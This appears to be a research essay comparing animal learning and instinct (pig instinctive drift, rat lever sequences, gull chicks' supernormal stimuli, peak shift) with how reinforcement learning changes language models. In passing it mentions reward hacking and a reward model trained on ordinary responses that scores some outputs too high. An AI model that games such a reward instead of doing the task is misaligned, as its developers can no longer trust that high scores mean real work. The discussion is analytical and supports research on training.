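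Breland and Breland call this "instinctive drift," in which a learned behavior gradually gives way to an instinctive one. Each animal drifted toward its species' way of getting food. Pigs root in the ground, chickens break open seed pods and kill insects, and a raccoon's rubbing may remove the shell from a crayfish.

The rubbing and rooting took extra effort and delayed the food, which the animals could have earned just by doing what they had already learned. In reward hacking, by contrast, the unwanted behavior earns the high score. Laziness does not explain the drift either, because making the pigs hungrier made it worse.

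Autoshaping, discovered seven years after Breland and Breland wrote, could explain the drift. The coin regularly comes before food, as the pigeon's light does, so it becomes a signal for food and sets off the pig's feeding routine. The pig then treats the coin as something to root up. This would explain why hunger made the drift worse, since hunger is part of the trigger for feeding. It would also explain why the drift could appear long after training had succeeded, if the coin had to come before food many times to become a strong enough signal.

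The evidence is trainers' descriptions, with few counts and no control groups. It shows that drift can overwhelm a well-trained behavior, but not how often this happens. Most of the chickens trained on the capsule task learned it and kept doing it properly.

### Rats that build their own sequence

Trainers can also teach an animal a movement it has never made. They reward rough versions first and then only closer ones, a method psychologists call shaping. Hogan notes that rewards in shaping select small pieces of movement, and that the animal must repeat the pieces in sequence many times before they form a new routine.

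*Motor Cortex Is Required for Learning but Not for Executing* (Kawai, Markman and colleagues, 2015) introduced a task of this kind for rats. A rat gets water for pressing a lever twice, about 700 milliseconds apart. After a failed attempt, it must leave the lever alone for 1.2 seconds before trying again. *Distinct roles for motor cortical and thalamic inputs to striatum* (Wolff, Ko and Ölveczky, 2022) used the same task and describes how rats solve it. Over about a month of shaping, each rat develops its own sequence of movements that fills the time between presses. The sequence becomes more complex, smoother and more precisely timed, until the rat performs it nearly the same way each time.

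Kawai and colleagues tested what the motor cortex, a region at the brain's surface that helps control movement, contributes to this. Ölveczky (2015) compared 15 intact rats with 11 whose motor cortex was damaged before training, and concluded that rats need the motor cortex to learn the skill. Rats that had already learned their sequences could still perform them after the same damage. According to Harvard Gazette's *Creatures of habit* (2015), Ölveczky had assumed that the motor cortex controls learned skills, while more primitive circuits beneath the cortex support instinctive behavior.

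Wolff and colleagues looked for the circuits that do run the skill. They focused on the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain that receives signals from the motor cortex. The table combines their results with those of earlier experiments on the same task.

| What the researchers disabled | Before training | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| Motor cortex | Rats failed to learn | Rats kept their sequences |
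| Motor cortex neurons that connect to the dorsolateral striatum | Rats failed to learn | Rats kept their sequences |
| Dorsolateral striatum | Rats failed to learn | Rats went back to ordinary presses |

Rats in the comparison group needed about 18,600 trials on average to master the task. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum had not mastered it after 30,000 trials, and some still had not after more than 60,000. Rats with damage to a neighboring part of the striatum, or to the cortex that processes touch, did learn the task, so brain damage in general can't explain the failure.

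After damage to the striatum, the trained rats lost their individual sequences but went back to the ordinary presses that rats use early in training, which look much alike from one rat to another. This is the best evidence that the rats had built a skill, because each rat must have acquired its sequence as something separate from those presses. By contrast, in a treadmill task that rats solve by adjusting how they run and wait, damage to the same region can change a rat's speed, but the rat still runs.

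The findings about motor cortex may not apply to all skills. *Cortex commands the performance of skilled movement* (2015) reports that mice trained to reach for a food pellet could not start or carry out the reach properly when researchers briefly switched off their cortex with light. The results may differ because reaching depends on the pellet's exact position, while the lever task mainly requires good timing. One unusual rat in the experiment by Kawai and colleagues fits this explanation, since it aimed precisely at the lever and got worse after the damage to its motor cortex. The disagreement is about which part of the brain performs a learned skill, and it doesn't weaken the evidence that the rats built one.

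The rats probably built their sequences at least partly from movements they could already make. The sequences include ordinary lever presses, and the other parts may well be movements any rat can make. This fits the joining hypothesis, and nothing in the experiments supports the stronger creation hypothesis.

### The chick's feeding sequence

The chick's feeding behavior lies between these cases. A young chick can peck, scratch the ground and walk, and it combines these movements into effective foraging before any practice. Hogan found that this sequence, unlike dustbathing, breaks down if it never gets the chick food. Hogan suggests that each chick's experience forms new connections between hunger and the individual movements, and that these block the connections that developed before hatching or soon after.

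Chicks peck within a few hours of hatching, but hunger does not affect their pecking until they are about three days old. Hogan found in experiments that the experience of pecking and then swallowing was necessary and sufficient for this change. Before then, a chick can peck and can be hungry, but hunger does not make it peck. Chicks also have to learn what food looks like. From the first day, they associate the look of an object with its taste and feel, and they sort objects into food and non-food before hunger affects their pecking.

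When hunger becomes a trigger for pecking, the chick retunes a movement it already had. If Hogan is right about the new connections, the chick also reorganizes the whole feeding sequence out of the same movements, which is closer to building a skill. This complicates any comparison of behavior before and after training, because a young chick and an older one both forage but may use different connections to do so.

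### Which conditions favor building a skill?

No experiment here varied the conditions for retuning and skill building side by side, so we can only compare them across different tasks and species. The clearest difference is whether something the animal already does will earn the reward. A hamster can earn seeds by scrabbling, and a pigeon can earn grain by pecking, so each only needs to repeat an existing behavior more often or in a new place. A rat's ordinary lever presses are seldom 700 milliseconds apart, so doing more of them is not enough when the reward requires that gap.

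Giving an animal a task it cannot yet solve does not by itself teach it a skill. The trainer usually has to shape the behavior, and the animal needs a great deal of practice. The rats took thousands of trials to master a gap of less than a second, and an experimenter who had stopped after a few hundred might have concluded that reward only makes rats press more.

Even then, a new skill may not last if the task contains strong triggers for an older routine. The pigs had practiced carrying coins for weeks and were good at it, but they were hungry, and the coins regularly came before food. For the same reason, rats in the timing task might have gnawed the lever. They didn't, perhaps because they were working for water or because gnawing would have spoiled the timing, but the pigs kept rooting even though it lost them food.

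If the first of these conditions also holds for language models, whether reinforcement learning retunes existing behavior or builds new skills will depend partly on the choice of training problems. When developers leave out problems that the starting model rarely solves, its existing routines often work on the rest, so much of the improvement can come from using those routines more reliably. Long training on harder problems, with partial credit, is more likely to build new skills.

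## Why can an exaggerated cue work better than the real one?

An animal sometimes responds more strongly to an artificial object than to the natural one its behavior evolved for. Ethologists call the artificial object a supernormal stimulus. It usually exaggerates some feature of the natural cue, such as its size, color or contrast. The behavior itself stays the same. A gull chick pecks at a striped stick much as it pecks at its parent's bill, but it pecks at the stick more.

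### Eggs, rods and beer bottles

Many ground-nesting birds roll a stray egg back into the nest and sit on it. Tinbergen and others gave such birds a choice between a real egg and a model. Oystercatchers preferred a giant model to their own egg, although the model was far too big to sit on properly. Ross-Smith also lists preferences for particular egg sizes or colors in herring gulls, greylag geese and pied flycatchers.

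Tinbergen and Perdeck showed newly hatched herring gull chicks a series of model heads, each slightly altered, and counted the pecks. The most effective object they found was a long, thin red rod with three white bands near its pointed end, which hardly looked like a head. They did no statistical test, but Ross-Smith found the same effect in 31 lesser black-backed gull chicks from an incubator. These chicks pecked at the rod an average of 21.7 times in 30 seconds, compared with 17.1 times at a normal card head.

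*Beetles on the Bottle* (Gwynne and Rentz, 1983) describes male jewel beetles in Australia trying to mate with beer bottles. After finding several males on discarded bottles, the researchers put four bottles on open ground where flying beetles could see them. Within 30 minutes, two of the bottles had attracted beetles, and a total of six males mounted them, as quoted in KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013). All six stayed until the researchers removed them. Another male stayed on its bottle while ants bit its genitals.

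Gwynne and Rentz suggest that the males responded to the color of the glass and to light reflecting off its small bumps. The females are larger than the males and cannot fly, according to National Geographic's *Jewel beetles misplaced affection has deadly consequences*. A flying male presumably looks for something large and shiny on the ground, and a bottle is larger than any female.

This field test is weaker evidence than the egg and rod experiments, which compared the artificial object with a natural one or a model of it. Gwynne and Rentz put out only bottles, so their result shows that males accept a bottle and don't give up on it, but not that they would choose it over a female.

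### What Tinbergen changed in retelling the gull experiments

Tinbergen found that herring gull chicks peck most at a red patch on the bill, a result that most textbook accounts of sign stimuli include. Tinbergen (1948), in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, cites an earlier test by Goethe in which two chicks pecked 66 times at a stuffed head with the red patch and 26 times at one whose patch Goethe had painted yellow. Tinbergen noted that experimenters could extend the test to other colors.

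Tinbergen published his own experiment with several colors in a Dutch magazine the same year. In that experiment, the chicks pecked more at a black patch than at a red one. He later blamed a mistake in the method. He had shown the red model more often than the others, which gave the chicks more chances to lose interest in it, so he adjusted the figures to allow for this.

Carel ten Cate, a biologist at Leiden University, compared the original data with Tinbergen's later publications. Machteld (2013), a former student of ten Cate, reproduces the summary of his essay on the comparison. The essay concludes that Tinbergen's accounts of his method and findings became "more and more detached from the original data". Tinbergen eventually described an experiment he had never carried out, in which he showed every model equally often. In *Zilvermeeuwennieuws*, a later article for the same magazine,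 he cites the 1948 results as showing that newly hatched chicks tend to peck at all red objects when they beg.

*Taking science on faith* (2009), a blog post about the affair, counts ten publications in which the description shifted. It also says the chicks preferred any color other than red. This overstates the result, because the reversal ten Cate reports concerns the black patch.

Ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009), in *Tinbergen revisited*, first repeated the original procedure with replicas of the models, including the extra showings of red. Red again did not draw the most pecks, and the chicks lost interest in it more than in the other models. When the researchers then showed all the models equally often, red drew the most pecks and the order of the others stayed the same.

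Tinbergen's correction was therefore about right, although he had presented a calculation as if it were an observation. The replication also shows that an experimenter can easily misjudge a trigger, because a cue that an animal has seen too often can look weaker than one it has seen less.

### Why do chicks peck at the rod?

Tinbergen and Perdeck thought the rod resembles the parent's bill as a newly hatched chick first sees it, from below. At that angle the red spot looks long and thin. Ross-Smith tested this by also showing the 31 chicks a card model of the underside of a gull's head. If the explanation were right, this model should have drawn more pecks than the side view, but it drew about the same number, 16.2. The chicks did aim more of these pecks at the red spot, so the view from below may help them aim.

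Two other observations count against the explanation. The chicks' response to the rod grew stronger over their first two days, although according to Tinbergen and Perdeck it is useful only at the first feeding. Chicks of several gull species whose parents have no red spot also respond to exaggerated models.

The chicks may instead mistake the rod for food. Gulls often feed young chicks worms and small fish, and Ross-Smith found reddish, segmented ragworms in meals regurgitated by parents on Flat Holm. Ross-Smith tested which features of the rod mattered by adding them one at a time to a normal card head and showing the resulting heads to 22 chicks.

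| Model | Average pecks in 30 seconds |
|---|---|
| Normal head | 10.4 |
| Head with a thin bill | 10.5 |
| Head with a long bill | 11.1 |
| Head with a red bill | 13.9 |
| Head with three white stripes on the bill | 17.1 |
| Rod | 20.9 |

The stripes had the largest effect. No gull in this group has white stripes on its bill, but many worms have visible segments. In separate tests, the chicks also chose striped food over plain food. Conover and Miller had earlier found that chicks called at model heads but were nearly silent at rods, even while pecking them hard. They concluded that the chicks saw the rods as food and not as a parent.

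But a worm has far more than three segments, and models striped along their whole length did no better overall than models with three stripes. Ross-Smith suggests that a few stripes are enough because chicks usually see worms tangled in a mass of food. That may be right, but none of the experiments tested it, and Ross-Smith concludes that the link between the rod and food is still unproven.

The neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran has proposed that the chicks' preference is an accident of how their nervous system is wired, with no benefit to the chick. Ross-Smith did not design the experiments to test this idea and could not rule it out. Comparing many gull species would help. If they all responded to the rod the same way, an accident of wiring would be more likely, whereas differences between species would suggest that selection had shaped the response.

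### What a detector does outside its normal range

An innate trigger usually depends on only a few features. Tinbergen describes experiments by David Lack in which robins holding a territory attacked a bare tuft of red feathers but ignored a complete stuffed young robin with a brown breast. This simple trigger works well as long as nearly everything with red breast feathers is a rival. Natural selection can improve it only where mistakes leave the animal with fewer offspring, so it can't correct mistakes that never occur.

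Suppose a bird has to tell its eggs, which are up to 7 centimeters long, from smaller pebbles. It could follow the rule "the bigger the better" or the rule "the closer to 7 centimeters the better". Both rules rank the pebbles and eggs in the same order and disagree only about objects longer than 7 centimeters. If the bird's ancestors never met a round object that large, nothing in their history favored one rule over the other. A bird that happens to have the first rule will prefer a giant fake egg to its own. A reward model that has learned only from ordinary responses can have the same weakness, and some outputs then score too high because of it.

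The way features combine also makes exaggeration possible. Male grayling butterflies chase passing females, and they chase models of females more often if the models are dark, flutter and pass close by. Tinbergen reports that painting a white, gliding model dark improved it as much as making it flutter. He calls this heterogeneous summation, meaning that the strength of the response depends on the combined total of different features. An object that has a very strong version of one feature can therefore exceed the natural total, even if it lacks others completely.

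The gull chicks' pecks fit this rule closely. In the table above, the four features that Ross-Smith added separately raised the count by 0.1, 0.6, 3.5 and 6.7 pecks, or about 11 in all. The rod, which has all four features but no head, drew 10.5 more pecks than the normal head.

### Peak shift

Learning can also make an animal respond most to a cue it has never encountered. An animal that gets food for responding to one cue will also respond to similar cues, but less so the more they differ from the trained one. The curve of this decline is called a generalization gradient.

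Imagine a cue that varies along a scale, such as the brightness of a light. A trainer rewards an animal for responding at 50 and never rewards it at 60. Assume that the reward produces a bell-shaped gradient with its center at 50, a height of 1 and a width (standard deviation) of 10. The lack of reward produces a similar gradient of suppression with its center at 60 and a height of 0.6. The net response to a cue x is the first gradient minus the second:

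net(x) = exp(−(x − 50)² / 200) − 0.6 × exp(−(x − 60)² / 200)

| Cue | Response due to reward | Suppression | Net response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| 40 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| 46.5 | 0.94 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 55 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| 60 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

The net response is highest near 46.5, although the trainer never rewarded that cue. The gradient from reward is almost flat near its top, so moving from 50 to 46.5 lowers it by only 0.06. Suppression falls by 0.12 over the same distance, because 46.5 is farther from the unrewarded cue. Psychologists call this effect peak shift.

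H. M. Hanson demonstrated this effect in pigeons in 1959. The birds got food for pecking a key lit with light of 550 nanometers, a yellowish green. Birds trained only with this light later pecked most at about 550. Birds that had also learned that a slightly longer wavelength, such as 560, brought no food pecked most at about 540. The shift was larger when the unrewarded wavelength was closer to the rewarded one. The subtraction broadly predicts this. If the unrewarded cue in the example were at 80 instead of 60, the peak would move only to 49.8.

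Subtracting one gradient from the other predicts roughly where the peak falls but underestimates how strongly the pigeons responded there. In the example, the shifted peak reaches only 0.70, less than the 1.00 that reward alone would produce, but Hanson's pigeons pecked faster at their shifted peak than the comparison birds did at 550.

Researchers usually call these preferences peak shift when they are learned and supernormal when they are innate, although some argue that the two are essentially the same. Learning can't explain why chicks from an incubator peck at the rod, since no one had trained them. In 1975 the psychologist J. E. R. Staddon suggested that natural selection can have the same effect as Hanson's training. Birds that sit on objects smaller than an egg waste their time and leave fewer offspring, so small objects act like the unrewarded wavelength. If birds almost never come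 across objects larger than an egg, preferring them does no harm, so selection moves the preferred size away from small objects and doesn't correct the overshoot.

On this account, exaggeration should work mainly in the direction away from whatever an animal must not confuse with the real cue. If harmful mistakes were equally common in both directions, the animal's preferred cue should stay close to the real one.

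### Evolutionary traps

A harmless preference for exaggerated cues can become harmful when objects that trigger it appear in the environment. Biologists call this an evolutionary trap when the environment changes faster than a species can adapt, and a cue that once led to a good result now leads animals to harm themselves. For example, a male beetle trying to mate with a beer bottle is not mating with a female, and ants or the sun may kill it. *The Giant Jewel Beetle That Mates With Beer Bottles*, a popular article on the species, reports that Gwynne and Rentz thought such human interference could affect the beetle's evolution.

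Males that ignored bottles would presumably leave more offspring, so selection could correct the mistake, but only over generations. A male could correct it sooner by learning to give up after failing to mate, but none of the six males in the field test gave up.

An ordinary cue is enough to create a trap if it no longer predicts the result it used to. An exaggerated cue makes the trap worse because the animal may prefer it even when the real thing is available.

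Other species can also supply exaggerated cues. Common cuckoos lay their eggs in other birds' nests, and according to Ross-Smith, their chicks' large, colorful mouths and intense begging calls stimulate the host parents more than the hosts' own young do. Predators may attract prey in a similar way. Haddock and Dunn (2015), in *Fluorescent proteins function as a prey attractant*, tested a jellyfish with green fluorescent bands near the tips of its tentacles. They put young rockfish in a tank with the jellyfish behind a clear barrier. Under blue light, which makes the bands glow, the fish struck at the barrier nearly seven times as often as they did with no jellyfish or with a white dome of the same size. Under yellow or white light, where the glow did not stand out, the jellyfish made no significant difference.

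Haddock and Dunn also shone a green laser pointer on the seabed around coral reefs. Wrasses and goatfish chased the dot for many minutes and across many meters, and some bit at it. The researchers interpret such bright spots as supernormal stimuli, but they did not compare the tentacles or the dot with real prey, so it is unclear whether the fish found them more attractive than food or just worth investigating.

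### When exaggeration fails

Many exaggerated cues have no effect. A longer or thinner bill hardly changed how often Ross-Smith's chicks pecked at a normal head. The rod drew the most pecks at a diameter of 3 to 4.5 millimeters, and fewer when it was thinner or thicker. The chicks also preferred stripes 2 to 3 millimeters wide to stripes of 1 millimeter, but wider stripes did not increase pecking further.

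Adding exaggerated features can also weaken a response. In another experiment, Ross-Smith showed 22 chicks a normal head, the rod and four heads that each had three of the rod's four features. The rod drew 22.0 pecks, not significantly more than the normal head's 20.1, though the other exciting models had probably raised the normal head's count. A head that was long, thin and red but had no stripes drew only 14.1 pecks, significantly fewer than the normal head.

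Some detectors respond to proportions, so making a cue bigger does not always make it work better. Young thrushes beg toward the part of a model parent bird that looks like a head, and Tinbergen tested models with two "heads" of different sizes. A 1-centimeter head worked better than a 3-centimeter one when the body was 4 centimeters across, but the nestlings gaped at the larger head when the body was 8 centimeters across.

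An exaggerated cue can also set off a competing routine. Tinbergen found that herring gulls sat equally readily on blue, yellow, black and white eggs, but threw red objects out of the nest. When he offered one gull a bright red wooden egg of normal shape, it repeatedly began to sit down and then pecked at the egg instead. When it did manage to sit, it settled, because it could feel the egg and the color no longer affected it. The reef fish responded differently at night, when the laser beam was much brighter against the dark, and fled from it.

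A preference for something that never occurs in nature may still be useful if it comes from a response that helps the animal elsewhere. Females of several fish species prefer red males even where the males of their own species are not red. Ross-Smith cites the explanation that red marks foods rich in carotenoids, pigments that many animals need for their health. *The Pecking Response of Young Arctic Terns Sterna macrura* also separates preferences by origin. It attributes the chicks' response to movement to how the eye works in general, but suggests that their strong response to blue may be an adaptation to being fed fish.

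Gulls have not evolved bills like the rod, even though white stripes make chicks peck more. Ross-Smith suggests that chicks would waste energy pecking at such a bill and might keep pecking when they should be eating. The red spot may also be more useful to adults than stripes would be. Its color depends on carotenoids from the diet, and in several gull species, birds with larger or brighter spots tend to be in better condition, so a gull can use the spot to judge its mate.

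## Is a pretrained behavior enough like an instinct?

A young vervet that gives an eagle call at a falling leaf is running a working routine on the wrong occasion. If reinforcement learning mostly retunes triggers, language models should make similar mistakes. The argument for this has three premises:

1. Pretraining leaves a language model with a large repertoire of behaviors.
2. Reward mostly changes when the model runs those behaviors.
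3. A trigger that a learner has tuned on narrow experience misfires in other situations.

It follows that a model trained with reward should sometimes run a competent behavior where it doesn't belong, as animals with mistuned triggers do.

### What each premise needs

The behaviors in the repertoire can be learned, but the premise requires that they exist before any reward and be complete enough to run when triggered. Qwen-2.5-3B meets this condition for checking and backtracking far better than Llama-3.2-3B does, so researchers have to test the premise separately for each model and behavior.

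The premise about reward requires a way to tell a change in when a behavior runs from a change in the behavior itself. Wang and colleagues provide one for the opening of a response. If x is the prompt, c the first few tokens and y the rest of the response, then

p(c, y | x) = p(c | x) × p(y | x, c)

The first factor is the probability of the opening, and the second is the probability of the continuation given that opening. Suppose a base model opens in a careful style on 20 percent of attempts, and solves 80 percent of problems after such an opening but only 30 percent after any other. Its overall accuracy is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 40 percent. Pure retuning would change only the share of careful openings, and raising that share to 90 percent would raise accuracy to 75 percent.

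Wang and colleagues compared Olmo-3-7B before and after reinforcement learning and found that the two models' predictions differed most at the first two tokens. But the formula applies wherever we divide the response, and a long answer has many points where one behavior stops and another begins.

The premise about misfiring requires only that a learner respond to new cues according to their similarity to old ones. It holds for triggers that animals learn, as with Hanson's pigeons, and selection can leave innate triggers with the same weakness. It should also hold for new skills, because a new skill needs a trigger too, and narrow training can tune that trigger badly. Trained models should therefore produce some behaviors in the wrong situations even if reward builds many skills. But if reward mostly retunes triggers, those behaviors should be ones the base model could already produce.

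### Pretrained behaviors are learned too

An instinct ordinarily means something an animal can do without learning it, whereas a base model learned everything it does from text. Wang and colleagues compare the effect of opening words to Pavlov's experiments, in which dogs learned to salivate at a bell that regularly preceded food. They replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a sample of Olmo-3-7B's mid-training data and repeated that stage of training. When they made responses begin with "Chicken", accuracy was 37.2 percent, compared with 2.4 percent after training on the unedited data. The model had learned to link the opening word with the reasoning, just as it might learn a link from reward.

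The argument requires only that a model have the behavior before reinforcement learning, even if it learned that behavior in pretraining. A base model may be able to check its arithmetic before anyone rewards it for doing so, just as a chick can make bathing movements before it finds any dust.

A base model learns its behaviors from text in which people used them for some purpose, so the behaviors come with triggers, unlike the chick's movements, which develop with almost no connection to dust. These triggers can survive later training. "Okay" still led to reasoning after Wang and colleagues removed the word from the mid-training data, perhaps because the model had already learned that link in pretraining.

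The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whom Willison quotes, is hesitant to take inspiration from animal brains because developers train models to imitate what people have put on the internet. He calls the models "ghosts" rather than animals. Imitation also makes a model's repertoire less reliable than an animal's. Natural selection tends to remove routines that leave an animal with fewer offspring, but a model trained to predict text also learns the mistakes that people write down. A bad cue may therefore trigger either a bad routine or a good one in the wrong situation.

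### Evolution is not pretraining

The comparison would be much weaker if it treated evolution as a form of pretraining. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) argues that the two work at different levels. Evolution selects genomes, each genome sets up a brain that learns for itself, and most of what the brain learns is lost when the animal dies. Developers, by contrast, adjust a model's weights directly. Pope estimates that a human brain, updating twice per second, makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution takes one step. On this view, evolution is more like searching over network designs and reward functions by training a new network from scratch to test each candidate.

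*“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (Byrnes, 2026) supports this view with the hypothesis that more than 90 percent of the human brain by volume, including the cortex, starts out useless and becomes useful only by learning. The genome gives these regions learning rules, a wiring plan and settings such as learning rates, but no finished behaviors.

Pope also rejects the idea that evolution trained people in the ancestral environment and then deployed them in the modern one. People alive today are new systems that learned their habits in the modern environment, so a habit that our ancestors lacked is not an example of a trained system failing in new surroundings.

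These are good objections to predicting AI behavior from human evolution, but the argument here relies mainly on what a single animal learns during its life. A pigeon that has learned to peck at one color and then sees another is a trained system in a new situation. Pope considers such learning more informative than evolution, although mainly because evolution is so uninformative.

Byrnes also accepts that animals have built-in routines, and places them mostly in the brainstem and hypothalamus. Mice, for example, have a brainstem circuit that detects birds overhead and connects directly to a circuit for running away. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, Zador (2019) gives innate behavior a larger role. Colts can walk within hours of birth and spiders are born ready to hunt, which Zador thinks leaves too little time for learning to explain these abilities.

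The objection does weaken the evidence from evolved triggers, such as the jewel beetle's attraction to bottles. Selection shaped that trigger over many generations because some males left more offspring than others. The beetles show what a crude detector does outside its normal conditions, but only tests on models can show whether training with reward produces equally crude detectors.

### Do "innate" and "learned" divide behavior at all?

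Early ethologists raised animals without any chance to learn a behavior, and called it innate if it appeared anyway. The psychologist Daniel Lehrman objected in 1953 that this shows only that the animal didn't need the experience the experimenter had removed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009), Tinbergen came to agree, and by the 1960s he considered it "heuristically harmful" to call behaviors innate.

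*Development evolving* (Blumberg, 2016) describes cases in which the necessary experience is easy to miss. Newly hatched ducklings are drawn to their mother's call without any obvious experience of it. Gilbert Gottlieb found that this attraction depends on the sounds the ducklings make as embryos. He could make hatchlings prefer another species' call by changing the embryos' experience.

Even experience of gravity can be necessary for an instinct to develop. Newborn rats turn over at once when an experimenter releases them upside down in warm water. Pups whose mothers had spent part of the pregnancy on the Space Shuttle often sank on their backs without trying to turn, but after a week on Earth they turned over normally.

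Dhein's *In Defense of Instinct Concepts* replies that Lehrman's criticism applies to research on how a behavior develops. Biologists can work out which nerve cells make an adult toad shoot out its tongue without knowing how those cells came to be connected. We can likewise ask which behaviors a base model has before reinforcement learning, however it acquired them.

Lehrman's point about experiments does apply to language models. If an RL-Zero model learns to reason well, we know it didn't need fine-tuning on demonstrations, but it may still have needed its mid-training data.

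Blumberg lists eight meanings of "instinct", among them "not learned", "unchanged once developed" and "served by a distinct module in the brain". Shea (2012), in *New thinking, innateness and inherited representation*, warns that inferring one such property from another is unreliable. The same mistake is easy to make with base models. A model's ability to check its arithmetic before reinforcement learning doesn't imply that later training leaves the check unchanged, or that a distinct part of the network carries it out.

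### Flexible search and fixed acts

Biologists distinguish appetitive behavior, the flexible search that brings an animal to its goal, from consummatory behavior, the fixed acts it performs when it gets there. A mother rat will climb over a barrier or walk around it to reach a stray pup, but may then pick the pup up in much the same way every time. In *(Appetitive, Consummatory) ≈ (RL, reflex)*, Byrnes attributes the flexible part to reinforcement learning and the fixed acts to innate programs in the brainstem. This is a problem for comparing pretrained behavior to instinct, because a model working through a hard proof seems more like the rat getting around the barrier than the rat picking up the pup.

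Byrnes adds that reinforcement learning can also affect when an animal starts a fixed act. Reward may teach an animal when to sneeze, or when to "press the X button", as Byrnes puts it, but it doesn't teach the animal which muscles to use. This is retuning in the sense used here. Dhein finds the same idea in Lorenz, who thought animals learn to trigger their instincts.

Byrnes also notes that reinforcement learning can produce a rigid behavior if there is only one good way to reach a goal and every animal discovers it early. A behavior that looks the same every time may therefore have been learned through reward. The comparison to instinct fits short, repetitive behaviors, such as checking a sum or opening with a refusal, better than long solutions whose steps depend on the problem.

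### One set of weights

The circuit that carries out a sneeze is largely separate from the parts of the brain that learn from reward, so an animal can learn when to sneeze without changing how it sneezes. A language model has no such separation. The same weights may help determine both when the model starts a check and how it carries out the check, so an update that changes one could also change the other.

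One way to judge whether training has changed the routines is to measure how many of the model's weights it has changed. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning left most weights effectively unchanged in ten models, and in some cases altered only about 5 percent of them. But 5 percent of a model with 7 billion weights is 350 million, which is enough to encode new routines.

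Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They used reinforcement learning to train only 13 numbers in a version of Qwen2.5 with about 8 billion parameters, and the model reached 91 percent accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Those numbers take up 26 bytes, as much as the sentence "Check each step carefully." in plain text. They can hardly contain a method for solving word problems, so the model must have had most of that method already. Supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance.

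Steering vectors also suggest that fine-tuning leaves much of a model's internal organization in place. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) found that vectors trained in one model often kept some of their effect in a closely related model.

In one case, however, the trigger and the routine are hard to separate. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) describes a steering vector computed from a base model's activations. Adding it caused backtracking in a reasoning model fine-tuned from that base model, but not in the base model itself. A vector computed from the reasoning model did not cause backtracking in the base model either.

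The base model apparently already had a representation that fine-tuning later connected to backtracking, much as experience connects a chick's hunger to its pecking. If some other cue could already make the base model backtrack, fine-tuning added a trigger; otherwise, it may have built the backtracking routine as well.

A trigger and a routine can share weights and still be distinct if one can change while the other stays the same. Researchers can test this by comparing the checks a model makes before and after training. If the trained model checks more often but makes the same kinds of errors when it does, training has changed the trigger and left the routine largely unchanged.

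### How large is a single behavior?

Whether training retunes triggers or builds skills also depends on what we count as one behavior. If each token is a behavior, then all training is retuning, even pretraining from random weights. A language model assigns some probability to every token after any text, so it can already produce them all, and training only changes which ones are likely in which context.

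Now suppose each complete solution counts as a behavior. If a solution has 200 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.9, it will write that exact solution with probability 0.9^200, or about one time in 1.4 billion. Under this definition, nearly every solution is a new behavior, and almost all training builds skills, even training that only changes how the model phrases its answers.

Psychologists face the same problem with animals. *Not so Basic Instinct* (2026) compares instincts with the sequences that trainers teach, in which completing one act cues the next. A rat may learn to press a lever and then climb a ladder to reach food. We could say that climbing has a new trigger, or that the rat has learned a new skill made of two old acts. Text generation is also this kind of sequence, because each token becomes part of the cue for the next.

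*Skill Neologisms* (2026) uses Arora and Goyal's definition of skills as reusable procedures, such as arithmetic operations. A passage of text can require several skills together. The definition excludes most single tokens and one-off solutions, but leaves open whether a combination of skills is itself a skill. A set of 1,000 skills contains about 8 trillion groups of five, more than the number of tokens in Olmo 3's pretraining. If every group counted as a separate skill, a model would constantly need new skills.

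A more usable rule counts something as a routine if a cue can trigger it without the steps that usually surround it and the model reuses it across tasks. A token such as "Okay" can be a trigger, but it isn't a routine, because making the model write it supplies the whole behavior instead of triggering it. A complete solution isn't a routine either, because it solves only one problem.

By this rule, training has retuned a trigger if some cue could already bring out the routine in the base model. It has built a skill if no cue could bring out the routine before training but one can afterward, on more than one task. Failing to find a cue is weak evidence that none exists, so conclusions about new skills will usually be less certain than conclusions about retuning.

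A routine can contain smaller routines. For example, checking a result may involve subtraction, and the same training could build the checking routine while making subtraction more frequent. Anyone who says training retuned a behavior therefore has to specify which one. Routines can also merge. *Simplification, Innateness, and the Absorption of Meaning from Context* argues that innate behavior evolves when elements under separate control combine into a single unit. If practice does the same in a language model, what counts as a single routine may change during training.

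Backtracking easily fits the comparison to an instinct. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) tested a steering vector for backtracking on 50 new reasoning tasks. Adding the vector made the models backtrack more, and subtracting it made them backtrack less. A cue can therefore trigger backtracking on its own, and the models use it across tasks. When reinforcement learning makes Qwen-2.5-3B backtrack more often on Countdown, it retunes a trigger, because the base model already backtracked there.

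Building a KD-tree is harder to classify. A binary search tree puts smaller numbers to the left of each branch and larger ones to the right. A KD-tree does this for points in space, so the model must split the points along one dimension at each branch. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on basic one-dimensional skills improved KD-tree construction only slightly, and much less than training on KD-trees directly.

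The researchers describe splitting as an unseen skill, but the base model may already have been able to do it when asked. If a prompt can get the base model to sort points by one coordinate and divide them in the middle, then direct training taught the model to use an existing routine in tree building. If no prompt can, but the trained model also splits points correctly in other geometry problems, then training created a new routine.

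A model that splits points correctly only when it builds KD-trees would be hard to classify. It would have learned something new, but under the rule this would not be a routine, because the model doesn't reuse it elsewhere. We could call it a narrow habit, but we could not tell from scores on whole trees whether the model had learned a habit or a routine.

### What the comparison still predicts

The objections leave little reason to call pretrained behaviors instincts, but they do not refute the simpler claim that models often have working behaviors before reinforcement learning changes when they use them. Researchers can still test predictions based on that claim.

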